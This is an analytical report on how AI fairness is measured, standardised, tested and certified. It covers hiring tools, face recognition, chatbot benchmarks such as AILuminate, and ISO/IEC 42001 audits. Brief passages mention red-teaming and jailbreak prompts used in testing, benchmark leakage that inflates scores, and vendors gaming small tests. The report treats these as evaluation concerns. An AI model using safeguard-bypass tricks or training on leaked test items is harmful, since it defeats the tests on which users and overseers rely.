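The EEOC has sent a plan to rescind its disparate-impact guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the commission had not issued the rule when the National Law Review described the plan. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

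Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, points out that the statute's disparate-impact provisions still cover AI hiring tools, and the courts, not the Justice Department, have the final say on what those provisions mean. Burrows chaired the EEOC and is defending the approach it took at the time, but the legal point does not depend on that. An employer could therefore still lose a disparate-impact case even though the EEOC has withdrawn the number employers used to spot that risk.

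### What the bias standards require

A standards committee could in principle choose a metric, a threshold and a list of groups, as the American agencies did. Besides SC 42's two documents, three others might specify these. The first is IEEE 7003-2024. The second is a voluntary standard on assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, which India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the telecommunications department, published in 2023. The third is prEN 18283, a draft European standard on bias written to support the EU's AI Act.

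| Document | Metric | Threshold | Protected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Lists several | None | No fixed list |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Organisation chooses and gives reasons | Organisation sets and justifies it before testing | Organisation identifies "at-risk groups" |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Organisation chooses | Organisation sets | Organisation identifies |
| India's telecom standard | Depends on the system | Depends on the system's bias risk | Depends on the system |
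| prEN 18283, as Napolitano describes it | Provider chooses and justifies one for each risk | Provider fixes it before testing | Provider starts from the EU Charter's list |

None of the five standards sets one metric and one threshold for every system. They differ mainly in how much a firm must commit to in advance and whether it must start from a list of groups chosen by someone else.

TR 24027 commits a firm to nothing, but it does give testers a shared vocabulary: by Smith's count it defines 23 types of bias.

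The final draft of TS 12791, which countries voted on in the summer of 2024, goes further. It requires an organisation to set tolerances for "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives the right results, before evaluating the system. The organisation must justify those tolerances and, if they concern the system's outputs, state them as numbers. The draft gives the example of a maximum false positive or false negative rate. The organisation must also record why it chose its metrics. If the system is less correct for one group than for another, it must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. The ISO/IEC text published in October 2024 has the same clause headings.

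TS 12791 defines an at-risk group as any set of stakeholders whom unwanted bias can harm. This can be an intersection of groups, such as older women, or a group that the data does not label. The draft describes a credit-rating system whose developer excludes gender from the training data but collects it separately so that testers can compare the system's results for men and women. Collecting it is useful because a lender that does not record gender cannot find out whether its model treats women worse.

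The specification leaves the metric open, but its central test favours metrics that measure correctness, because testers must compare functional correctness between groups. True positive rates, false positive rates and precision all measure some kind of correctness, but demographic parity does not, because it ignores whether the decisions were right. The hiring tool in the example could pass based on its two 80% figures, although its impact ratio is half the four-fifths rule's threshold. The draft mentions impact ratios as something a developer can try to improve during training. A developer that has identified a bias risk must also consider how outcomes are distributed between demographic groups, but does not have to make them equal.

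IEEE 7003-2024 is mostly about process. An organisation keeps a "bias profile", a running record of its decisions about bias over the system's life, and works out who the system could affect and whether the data represents them. Anyone who can read the profile can see the organisation's reasoning, but two organisations could follow the standard and still accept very different gaps between groups.

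The Indian standard comes closest to a test that produces a result. The assessor rates the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the metrics, and then tests the system against them. Linking the thresholds to the risk is sensible, since a gap that matters little in a film recommender could be serious in a loan model. But because the thresholds depend on the risk assessment, a good rating is informative to a buyer only if that assessment was sound.

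Davis and Schmidt (2025) conclude in *Standardised bias?* that the existing ISO documents avoid directly addressing what bias is and how to treat it. They attribute this to the difficulty of getting many countries to agree on a contested idea. They argue that European committees have an advantage because EU fundamental rights give them a common starting point.

### The European draft

prEN 18283 is the first real test of that advantage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the European Commission formally requested the standard, and a working draft circulated in March 2026. Napolitano reports that the draft opened for public comment in October. By early December it was therefore still a draft, and firms could not yet rely on it as a finished standard. The next step could be quick. In October 2025, the technical board of the European standards bodies decided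 that key AI standards could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual final vote, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation. The board allowed this but did not require it, and the separate standard on quality management still went to a final vote.

Under the draft as Napolitano describes it, a provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name to it) identifies the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For each risk, the provider chooses a metric, justifies it and sets the tolerated error before testing. It records all this in a bias profile, which goes into the technical documentation. The provider must show that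 the system is acceptable, so an inconclusive test should count against the provider. The draft requires testing the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing what happens to people afterwards.

The scope given in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) covers "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what those companies specified for the system. This wording could weaken the standard. Read narrowly, it would let the companies decide what counts as bias, because a difference they wanted would not be "unwanted".

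Facebook's job advertisements show why the wording of a fairness standard matters. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found the practice discriminatory in 2025. Meta replied that its algorithm is meant to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. If a company's specification is to show each job to the people most likely to click, the gap is a by-product of the system working as specified.

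The narrow reading is probably wrong. The word "includes" in the document's scope suggests that such bias is an addition to what the law already forbids, and the scope places the phrase in the context of the AI Act. A provider that could decide for itself what counts as bias would also have little reason to start from the Charter. But the Charter's list only determines which groups to examine. A provider could name sex as a risk, choose a metric based on how accurately the system predicts clicks, and justify a large gap in who sees the advertisement. The authorities would have to judge whether that justification is good enough. The committee could prevent much of the argument by changing the phrase to "bias that the law prohibits, and any further bias that the provider or deployer does not want".

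### Models that generate text

The metrics apply directly to a language model when its answer leads to a decision. If an employer asks a chatbot to read CVs and reply "interview" or "reject", a tester can fill in the confusion matrix as for any other classifier. The result applies only to that set-up, because a different instruction or model version could change it.

Fairness metrics based on error rates do not carry over to open-ended text. A story, a reference letter or a piece of medical advice has no single correct version, so nobody can count its false positives. The people treated unfairly may also be either the users or the people the text describes. For example, a model could treat all its users alike and still write every nurse as a woman.

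TS 12791 covers only classification and regression (predicting a number, such as a salary). However, one sentence in its final draft recommends testing generative AI with benchmarks, counterfactual prompts and prompts with very little context, such as the single word "leader".

The benchmarks BBQ, Winogender and RealToxicityPrompts measure different things. Many BBQ questions describe a scene without enough information to answer, such as asking which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with a phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and the tester counts how often the model chooses the stereotype instead. Winogender tests whether changing "he" to "she" in a sentence changes which person the model links the pronoun to. RealToxicityPrompts measures how offensive the model's text is when it continues the beginning of a sentence, but this compares groups only if the tester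 sorts the prompts by the group they mention. A good score on one benchmark does not imply a good score on another, and none measures who gets a job or a loan.

Counterfactual prompts are closer to the older metrics. A tester could give a model the same 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the names, and find that it recommends 300 candidates under one set of names and 270 under the other, an impact ratio of 0.9. The two sets of candidates have identical qualifications, so their base rates are equal and the conflict between the metrics need not arise. But matching the candidates also hides gaps caused by other differences between real applicants, such as their schools, career breaks and choice of words. A model that penalises a career break will penalise it under both names, so the tester will see no gap, even though women who apply may well be recommended less often.

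The draft suggests remedies for existing models, such as fine-tuning, output filters and instructions to avoid stereotypes. It sets no targets for the benchmarks, so a firm would again have to decide for itself when its model is good enough.

### Stating and justifying the choice

Choosing a fairness metric means deciding who bears the burden of a system's mistakes. In the hiring example, equalizing false positive rates let through twelve more unqualified people from group B, which takes up the employer's time and gives those people a chance they would not otherwise have had. A formula cannot determine whether that is an improvement. Critics of standards object that this is a value judgement, which a technical committee has no mandate to make.

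Supporters can reply that the committee can leave the choice of metric to each firm. A standard can require the firm to name its metric, give its reasons and set its limits before it tests. This is useful because, without it, the vendor in the example could run all five tests and publish only the two that came out at 80%. TS 12791 and the European draft both make such selective reporting harder.

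A vendor that knows the base rates can work out before testing which fairness metrics it is likely to fail, and choose one it expects to pass. If it knew that half of group A and a fifth of group B were qualified on paper, it would avoid demographic parity and choose equality of opportunity. It might give a respectable reason for the choice, such as wanting to treat qualified people alike.

The reply therefore depends on who reads the justification and whether they can reject it. Under TS 12791, the organisation declares which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The draft does not specify what happens if they are not. Business customers are better placed, because an AI producer must tell them about aspects of the system that can affect bias and justify anything it withholds for legal reasons.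 But an employer buying a hiring tool mostly wants to recruit good people and avoid lawsuits, and a rejected applicant may want something else. Under the European draft, an authority can examine the bias profile, but Napolitano objects that the people affected have no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose. If standards replaced the law, there might be no authority to examine the profile.

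A committee could instead set metrics for each use separately. A standard for hiring tools might require equal true positive rates and a minimum impact ratio, while one for fraud detection might limit the gap in false accusations between groups. Davis and Schmidt expect that covering the many uses of AI would require extensive documentation, and they warn that European standards could be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and social values.

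Legislatures have not settled the meaning of fairness themselves. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of four EU laws that govern AI, which says that the meaning of fairness as a legal term remains unclear. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks the AI Act and its technical standards are both unlikely to answer the legal and political questions the Act raises. Critics who want elected lawmakers to define fairness are therefore asking for something the EU has not yet done.

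The 1978 guidelines show that public bodies can commit to a numerical threshold, at least for a single use. Employers knew which groups to compare, how to compare them and roughly when a difference should concern them. The threshold also gave opponents a specific target, and after almost fifty years they may succeed in removing it. A standard that lets each firm choose its own threshold is much easier to agree on, because a country can vote for it without saying how much inequality it would accept.

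## How an AI system is tested against a standard

After a firm has chosen a fairness metric and a limit, someone has to run the system and calculate the metric. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the 2025 specification on AI testing, describes how to do this. It takes most of its method from an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. Anyone who follows the specification must also follow Part 2 of that series, on the test process, and Part 3, on the documents a tester has to produce. A hiring tool that sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject" can illustrate the steps.

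### The steps of a test

The tester starts by listing what could go wrong. TS 42119-2 suggests using checklists and going through the system's development process, decisions, model, data, inputs and outputs. For the hiring tool, the list might include training data with few women over 50, a model that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and "concept drift", a change in the applicants over time that makes the model less accurate.

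The tester then ranks these risks by how likely and how serious they are. Stuart Reid, who leads the working group on the 29119 series, explains in *Risk-Based Testing for AI* that exact figures are rarely available. Testers usually ask the developers whether a failure is of low, medium or high likelihood, and ask the business how much it would matter. The scores only put the risks in order, so a risk scored 9 deserves more testing than a risk scored 1, but not nine times as much. Many testers also set a cut-off score and do not test risks below it.

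The cut-off could be a problem for fairness, because the business estimates the impact. An employer with plenty of good applicants loses little when the tool rejects one of them, while the applicant loses a job. If the employer counts only its own loss, bias could fall below the cut-off. Reid advises testers to consult a wide variety of stakeholders, and TS 42119-2 recommends identifying and documenting them, but these are only recommendations, so the firm doesn't have to ask any applicants.

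Next, the tester decides what to do about each risk. TS 42119-2 lets a firm test for a risk, accept it, transfer it to somebody else or prepare a contingency plan. If the firm tests, it chooses the stage. Ordinary software goes through unit tests of small pieces of code, integration tests of how the pieces work together, system tests and acceptance tests. For AI, the specification adds data quality testing and model testing, which normally come between the unit and integration tests. Model testing is meant to catch bias, among other risks.

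The tester also chooses techniques for generating test cases. Equivalence partitioning divides the possible inputs into classes that the system should handle in the same way, and takes cases from each class. For the hiring tool, the classes could combine sex, age band and level of qualification. Often nobody knows the right output for a test case. Testers call this the test oracle problem, and ISO/IEC (2020) covered it in its earlier report on testing AI. Metamorphic testing helps with this problem. For example, a tester who swaps the names on identical CVs knows that the output should stay the same, without knowing what it should be.

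The test data must be separate from the data used to train the model and from the data used to choose between candidate models. Otherwise the test would include cases already used to build the model. Each past applicant also needs a label, "qualified" or "not qualified", which testers call the ground truth. Despite the name, these labels do not always match the real world, according to a note in the specification. Past discrimination can distort them, as it can distort base rates.

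The tester then runs the cases, records the outputs and compares them with the criterion. The criterion must come from another source, such as the tolerances a firm sets for itself under TS 12791. Finally, the tester writes a report, typically for a project manager or another insider. A pass lowers the estimated risk for those inputs in that test environment, but, as Reid points out, never to zero. TS 42119-2 describes repeating the model tests periodically as essential, because a system that passed at launch can get worse in use.

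This overview is the only one of the four parts below that ISO/IEC had published by mid-2026, according to ISO's list of projects.

| Part of the 42119 series | Subject | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| Part 3 | Verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods | Second final draft |
| Part 7 | Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) | Early draft |
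| Part 8 | Quality and safety of systems that answer prompts with text | Early draft |

Part 3 had reached a final draft, but ISO/IEC sent it back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Chatbot testers therefore have an agreed process for planning and documenting a test, but the series has no finished part on how to question a chatbot or grade its answers.

### How many people a fairness test needs

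Suppose the tester runs the hiring tool on 100 men and 100 women, and it selects 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio is 40% / 50% = 0.80, exactly on the line of the four-fifths rule. But another 200 applicants would probably have given a different ratio. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to calculate the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

SE = √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = 0.158

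Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × SE), or about 1.36, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.09. The result is compatible with a tool that selects women at about three-fifths of the men's rate, or one that slightly favours women. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same selection rates, the standard error is ten times smaller and the interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.83. The tester then knows that the true ratio is close to 0.80, but still can't tell whether it is above or below.

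Small tests are also easy to game. A tool with a true ratio of 0.75 has about a one-in-three chance of scoring 0.80 or better on 100 men and 100 women. A vendor who ran three such tests on fresh applicants would have roughly a 70% chance of getting at least one pass to show customers. If the tool selects half of the men, a tester would need about 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is below 0.80. Few employers have that many applicants, and the groups shrink quickly when the tester looks at combinations such as women over 50.

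Besides a metric and a threshold, a standard therefore needs a minimum sample size, a method of calculating the interval, and a rule for intervals that include the threshold. A lenient rule, which fails a tool only when the whole interval is below 0.80, would pass the tool in the small test, while a strict rule, which requires the whole interval to be above 0.80, would fail it. The lenient rule gives vendors a reason to test as few people as possible. The strict rule encourages them to collect more data, but it could fail a fair tool whose users will never have thousands of applicants. Pooling data from several employers would help, provided they use the tool in the same way.

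The standard should also fix the number of comparisons in advance and require the tester to report every test. If a tester compares 20 pairs of groups that the tool treats equally, using 95% intervals without adjusting for the number of comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will falsely suggest a difference (assuming the comparisons are independent).

### Face recognition and the NIST tests

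Face recognition shows what common measurement can achieve with large samples. NIST has tested vendors' face recognition software since 2000, in a programme now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers from any country can submit an algorithm for free, and NIST runs it on photographs they never see. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation on NIST's work, Patrick Grother (2026) lists the tests' features and stresses that they are benchmarks, not certification.

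The software converts each photograph into a string of numbers and calculates a similarity score for two of these strings. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A system normally uses one threshold for everyone, so if photographs of different people tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in another, that group will have more false positives.

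In December 2019 NIST published tests of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. NIST found that most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. False positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explains part of the gap.

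The two kinds of error need different remedies. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page attributes many false negatives to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall. Better cameras and lighting would help. But false positives vary between groups even in excellent photographs, so the developer has to change the algorithm or the operator has to change the threshold.

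Tiny error rates can produce many false matches when an algorithm searches a large database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025, shows this with a made-up example, in response to people who asked why the error rates in the 2019 report mattered. A database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. When the system searches for a woman who is not in the database, it compares her with 20,000 women, so the chance of a false match is about 20,000 / 100,000 = 20%. For a man it is 80,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.8%. In 1,000 such searches for each sex, the system would falsely match about 200 women and 8 men, even though women are the minority in the database.

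ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 is the international standard for estimating and reporting differences in the performance of biometric systems between demographic groups. It requires two summary measures. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and moves towards 1 as the errors concentrate in a few groups. The other measure is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have 1, 1, 2 and 16 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the geometric mean is (1 × 1 × 2 × 16)^(1/4) = 2.4, so the measure is 16 / 2.4 = 6.7.

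Two laboratories that follow the standard will at least calculate the same thing, which the general AI bias standards do not ensure. But neither measure shows how common the errors are. If the four groups had 1, 1, 2 and 16 false matches per million, the result would still be 6.7, although the software would make a tenth as many mistakes. Buyers therefore also need the error rate for each group, which NIST publishes.

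### Whether the published results improved the products

By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to NIST's one-to-one test, which compares pairs of photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE*. No general law requires them to take part. Accuracy has improved greatly. Grother shows two algorithms from 2014 failing to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, and two from 2024 and 2025 matching them easily. The leading software's remaining errors mostly involve very poor images, injuries, children and long gaps between photographs.

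Error rates still differ between groups. NIST's slides from December 2025 describe a test with about 860,000 search photographs and a database of about 350,000 people, sorted into eight groups by sex and region of birth. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database produced a false alarm. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or about 40% of searches. This is partly because the database held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave more chances for a mistake, but the rate per comparison was still about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

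Splitting the groups further reveals larger gaps. At a single threshold, an algorithm from Innovatrics mistook one Polish man aged 20 to 35 for another about once in 16,000 comparisons, and one Nigerian woman over 65 for another about once in 72. A test that reported only the average for each sex or country would have hidden most of this difference.

NIST says some developers have addressed the differences since 2019, but leading algorithms generally still make more errors for some groups than for others. The best algorithms show that the gaps are avoidable with current technology, so a developer whose algorithm has a 200-fold gap cannot blame the state of the art. The slides advise buyers to know their algorithm and set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate.

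Vendors clearly care about the rankings. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* described the French company Idemia advertising its NIST fairness scores in 2022, and an Idemia press release carried by asmag in August 2026 still claimed to be in the "top tier" for fairness. Vendors also seem to care about NIST's newer tests of software that estimates a person's age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps are shrinking among the newest entries.

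It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from publishing the results. Deep neural networks would have made face recognition more accurate even without NIST's rankings, and there is no comparable group of vendors whose results stayed secret. The market is also unusual because many of the customers are border agencies and police forces that read NIST's results before they buy, so a good score is worth money. Most plausibly, public comparison sped up work on errors that buyers already cared about and gave a few developers a reason to work on fairness too. That is a real success for voluntary testing, but it required a public laboratory, secret test data, millions of photographs and years of funding.

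### What happened in use

NIST tests facial recognition prototypes that developers send in, but police forces and shops use whichever version they have bought, at whatever threshold they choose. Some keep old algorithms for years. Many police searches also work without a threshold, so the system always returns a fixed number of faces, such as the eight most similar. If the suspect is not in the database, all eight are wrong, which makes the algorithm's false alarm rate 100% by design. Avoiding a misidentification then depends on an officer rejecting all eight, and people are bad at comparing strangers' faces.

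The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches, up to March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. No accuracy score would have prevented that mistake, but an officer could have noticed it by watching the video. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, with higher rates in shops that served mostly Black and Asian communities. In December 2023, four years after NIST warned of this kind of error, federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

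British police use face recognition both on live video and to search stored photographs. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its legal duty to consider equality, partly because it had not checked whether its live system was biased. That force and London's Metropolitan Police then had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, test the system. In 2023 NPL reported no statistically significant difference between groups at the strict threshold the forces used, but more false alarms for Black people at looser thresholds. The system made so few false alarms at the strict threshold that the test could have missed a sizeable gap between groups, just as 200 applicants are too few to settle an impact ratio.

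The tool for searching the Police National Database did much worse. In results that the Home Office published in December 2025, NPL found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The Guardian reported that month that police leaders had learned of the problem in 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but lowered it again after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

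In this case the measurement was good and the remedy was simple, but the forces rejected the remedy because they would have lost leads. The lower threshold instead harmed the people whom the searches wrongly returned. The case also gives little support to advocates of regulation, because the equality duty applied to the police throughout. However, a court ruling on that duty did lead to the tests of the live system.

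### AI Verify and the Singapore pilots

NIST's face recognition tests have two advantages that tests of text generators usually lack. Developers cannot see the test material, and the right answer depends only on whether two photographs show the same person, which is a matter of fact.

In 2022, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing conventional models that predict a category or a number. A company runs the toolkit on its own data, chooses a fairness metric and gets results by group, along with a checklist on its internal processes. AI Verify sets no pass mark. For text generators, IMDA later added Project Moonshot, a tool that runs benchmarks and attack prompts, and a "Starter Kit" of recommended tests. The 2025 draft of the kit covered invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to adversarial prompts.

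In 2025 IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI, in fields such as health care and finance, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair decided which risks mattered for its product and usually had to write or generate its own test cases, because ready-made ones did not fit. The pairs graded the answers using human experts, simple rules and other language models. The pilot's report did not rank the participants. It recommended testing the risks of the particular use, checking a system's intermediate steps as well as its final output, and using language models as graders only with care.

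This approach probably finds more real problems than a general benchmark would. A summariser of medical reports can fail in ways that testing with a list of offensive questions will not reveal. Yifan Jia, the head of the Singapore testing firm AIDX, also says in 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*, an article in a Korean technology newspaper, that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service. AIDX has about 10,000 test cases, covering risks such as threatening content, cultural bias and privacy. But when each tester uses different cases, a customer cannot compare two products, and a firm that takes part voluntarily can choose a tester and a scope that suit it.

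Singapore wants Part 8 of the 42119 series to make such tests more comparable. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the document will standardise methods for benchmarking and red teaming, building on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the "sandbox" that followed the pilot. Government institutes are working on similar guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of these institutes, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first document on best practice in July 2026.

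### AILuminate

MLCommons took the opposite approach with AILuminate, which gives every chatbot the same test. The first full version, from December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts, published half for practice and kept the other half secret for the official test. Each prompt asks for something the chatbot should refuse or handle carefully, and a group of specially trained language models grades each answer as acceptable or not.

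The share of unacceptable answers determines the grade. "Excellent" requires less than 0.1%. The other grades compare the chatbot with a reference score, which MLCommons derived from openly available models. "Very good" means fewer than half as many violations as the reference, "good" means a similar number, and "fair" and "poor" mean more. In the first results, no model was graded "excellent". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were among those graded "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o was "good", and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, was "poor". The companies have since replaced these models, but the results show that the test could distinguish between products.

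Test results are also subject to sampling error. If the official test uses about 12,000 prompts, a model at the limit for "excellent" gives 12 bad answers, and the 95% interval for its true rate of bad answers runs from about 0.05% to 0.17%. Each hazard has only about 1,000 prompts, so at that limit the result for a single hazard depends on one answer.

MLCommons's secret prompts are less well protected than NIST's photographs. A face recognition developer gives its software to NIST, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers receives every test question MLCommons sends. Even if the company has promised not to train on these questions, outsiders cannot check. Such leaks can inflate scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic questions to match a popular public benchmark and found that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new ones. Companies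 can also legitimately train on AILuminate's practice prompts, but this may teach a model to handle that style of question without making it safer in general. When MLCommons added known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards to its prompts in 2025, the share of safe answers fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

AILuminate's main limitation as a test of fairness is that it does not compare how a chatbot treats different groups. Its hate category checks whether the chatbot demeans people because of characteristics such as race or sex. A model could therefore earn a top grade and still recommend fewer women for interview.

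A tester could use the same tools to compare groups, but the results would depend heavily on the automated grader. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts about one group and 2% of prompts about another. The grader catches 80% of harmful answers but also wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. It would report rates of about 3.8% and 4.5%, so the second group's rate would look about one-fifth higher when it is actually double. Collecting more prompts would not help, because the error does not average out.

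The grader can also create a difference where none exists. Early software for detecting toxic comments rated harmless sentences as toxic because they contained words such as "gay", which often appeared in abuse in the training data. A grader with that fault would penalise a chatbot for mentioning gay people. A standard for such tests would therefore need to require people to check a sample of the grader's decisions and report its error rates separately for text about each group.

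## What certification and third-party audits show

Testers usually report on an AI system to someone inside the firm, so customers and rejected job applicants have to take the firm's word for the result. In certification, an outside body examines the firm and confirms in writing that it meets a standard, but people outside the firm then have to decide how far to trust that body.

### The chain of trust

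Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. ISO and IEC publish the standard but do not audit companies against it, so the vendor hires a private certification body, such as BSI in the UK. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or ANAB in the United States, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in others. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, Global ACI took over coordinating these evaluations from two older associations on 1 January 2026.

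| Organisation | Standard it has to meet | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body |
| Certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation body |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Other accreditors, through Global ACI |

The vendor pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. Some organisations also have more than one role. BSI votes on ISO standards as the UK's national standards body and sells certification against those standards. ANSI runs the secretariat of SC 42, the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and owns ANAB, an accreditor. Both organisations keep these functions separate internally, and the arrangement is much older than AI, but both earn more when more firms want certificates.

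### From scoping to surveillance

The vendor first chooses which products and activities the certificate will cover. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered only four of Amazon's AI products: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe.

The vendor then records in a "statement of applicability" which of the 38 controls in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 it applies, and justifies leaving out the rest. The controls are specific measures, such as assessing how a system could affect people. The vendor also has to audit itself before the certifier arrives.

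The certifier's audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the vendor's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They might ask for the risk assessment that covers bias, the latest test results and the name of the manager who approved the release. If they find a serious failure, the vendor must correct it before receiving the certificate. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

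Certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications. A surveillance audit is shorter than the initial audit and covers only some of the requirements. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings".

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds rules for certifiers. ISO's (2025) final draft requires an audit team to understand AI, the relevant law and the client's technical area, such as image recognition or fraud detection. Several people can supply this knowledge between them. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out the client's internal audits under another name. It may point out a weakness but not recommend a particular solution. It also needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

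Another rule requires the certifier to calculate the length of the audit mainly from the number of people who work on the client's AI systems. Without such a rule, certifiers could compete by offering shorter and cheaper audits.

Firms could buy certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, before there were AI-specific rules for the auditors who issued them. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 and that ISO/IEC 42006, which sets those rules, followed about 19 months later, in July 2025. Accreditors assessed the early certifiers against more general requirements. The early certificates still have some value, but a buyer who does not know the dates cannot tell them from certificates issued under the newer rules.

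### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that auditors looked at a sample of evidence and found that the organisation's way of managing AI met the standard's requirements at the time of the audit. The certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope and is not a test result for any product.

The hiring tool from the earlier example selected 20% of the unqualified people in group A and 5% of those in group B. Its vendor could still get a certificate if it identified bias as a risk, tested for it, recorded the 15-point gap and had the right manager accept the gap for stated reasons. The auditors could object if the vendor had set itself a limit of 5 percentage points and ignored the result, but not if it had set the limit at 20. The certificate therefore gives some assurance that a firm follows its own rules, but the firm decides the rules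 that matter most to applicants, such as how large a gap to allow.

One of Amazon's four certified services, Transcribe, turns speech into text. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found that on average they got about 35% of words wrong for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The companies have changed their systems since then, and the gap may be much smaller. But a customer cannot tell from the certificate, because an auditor can approve how a company manages a speech recogniser without knowing its error rates.

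Other holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certification include Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, also says that certification does not guarantee that Google's Gemini is free from bias or that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude. It still calls the standard AI's first global trust mark, because corporate customers value evidence of an outside review.

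Marketing departments tend to claim more than a certificate shows. G-P (2026), which sells a platform for employing people abroad, announced its certificate under a headline about setting the global standard for "Trust and Ethical AI in Global Employment". An applicant could easily take this to mean that somebody had checked how the company's AI treats applicants. The general rules for certifiers forbid clients to put a management system mark on a product, since people would read it as approval of the product, but a headline can give the same impression without breaking that rule.

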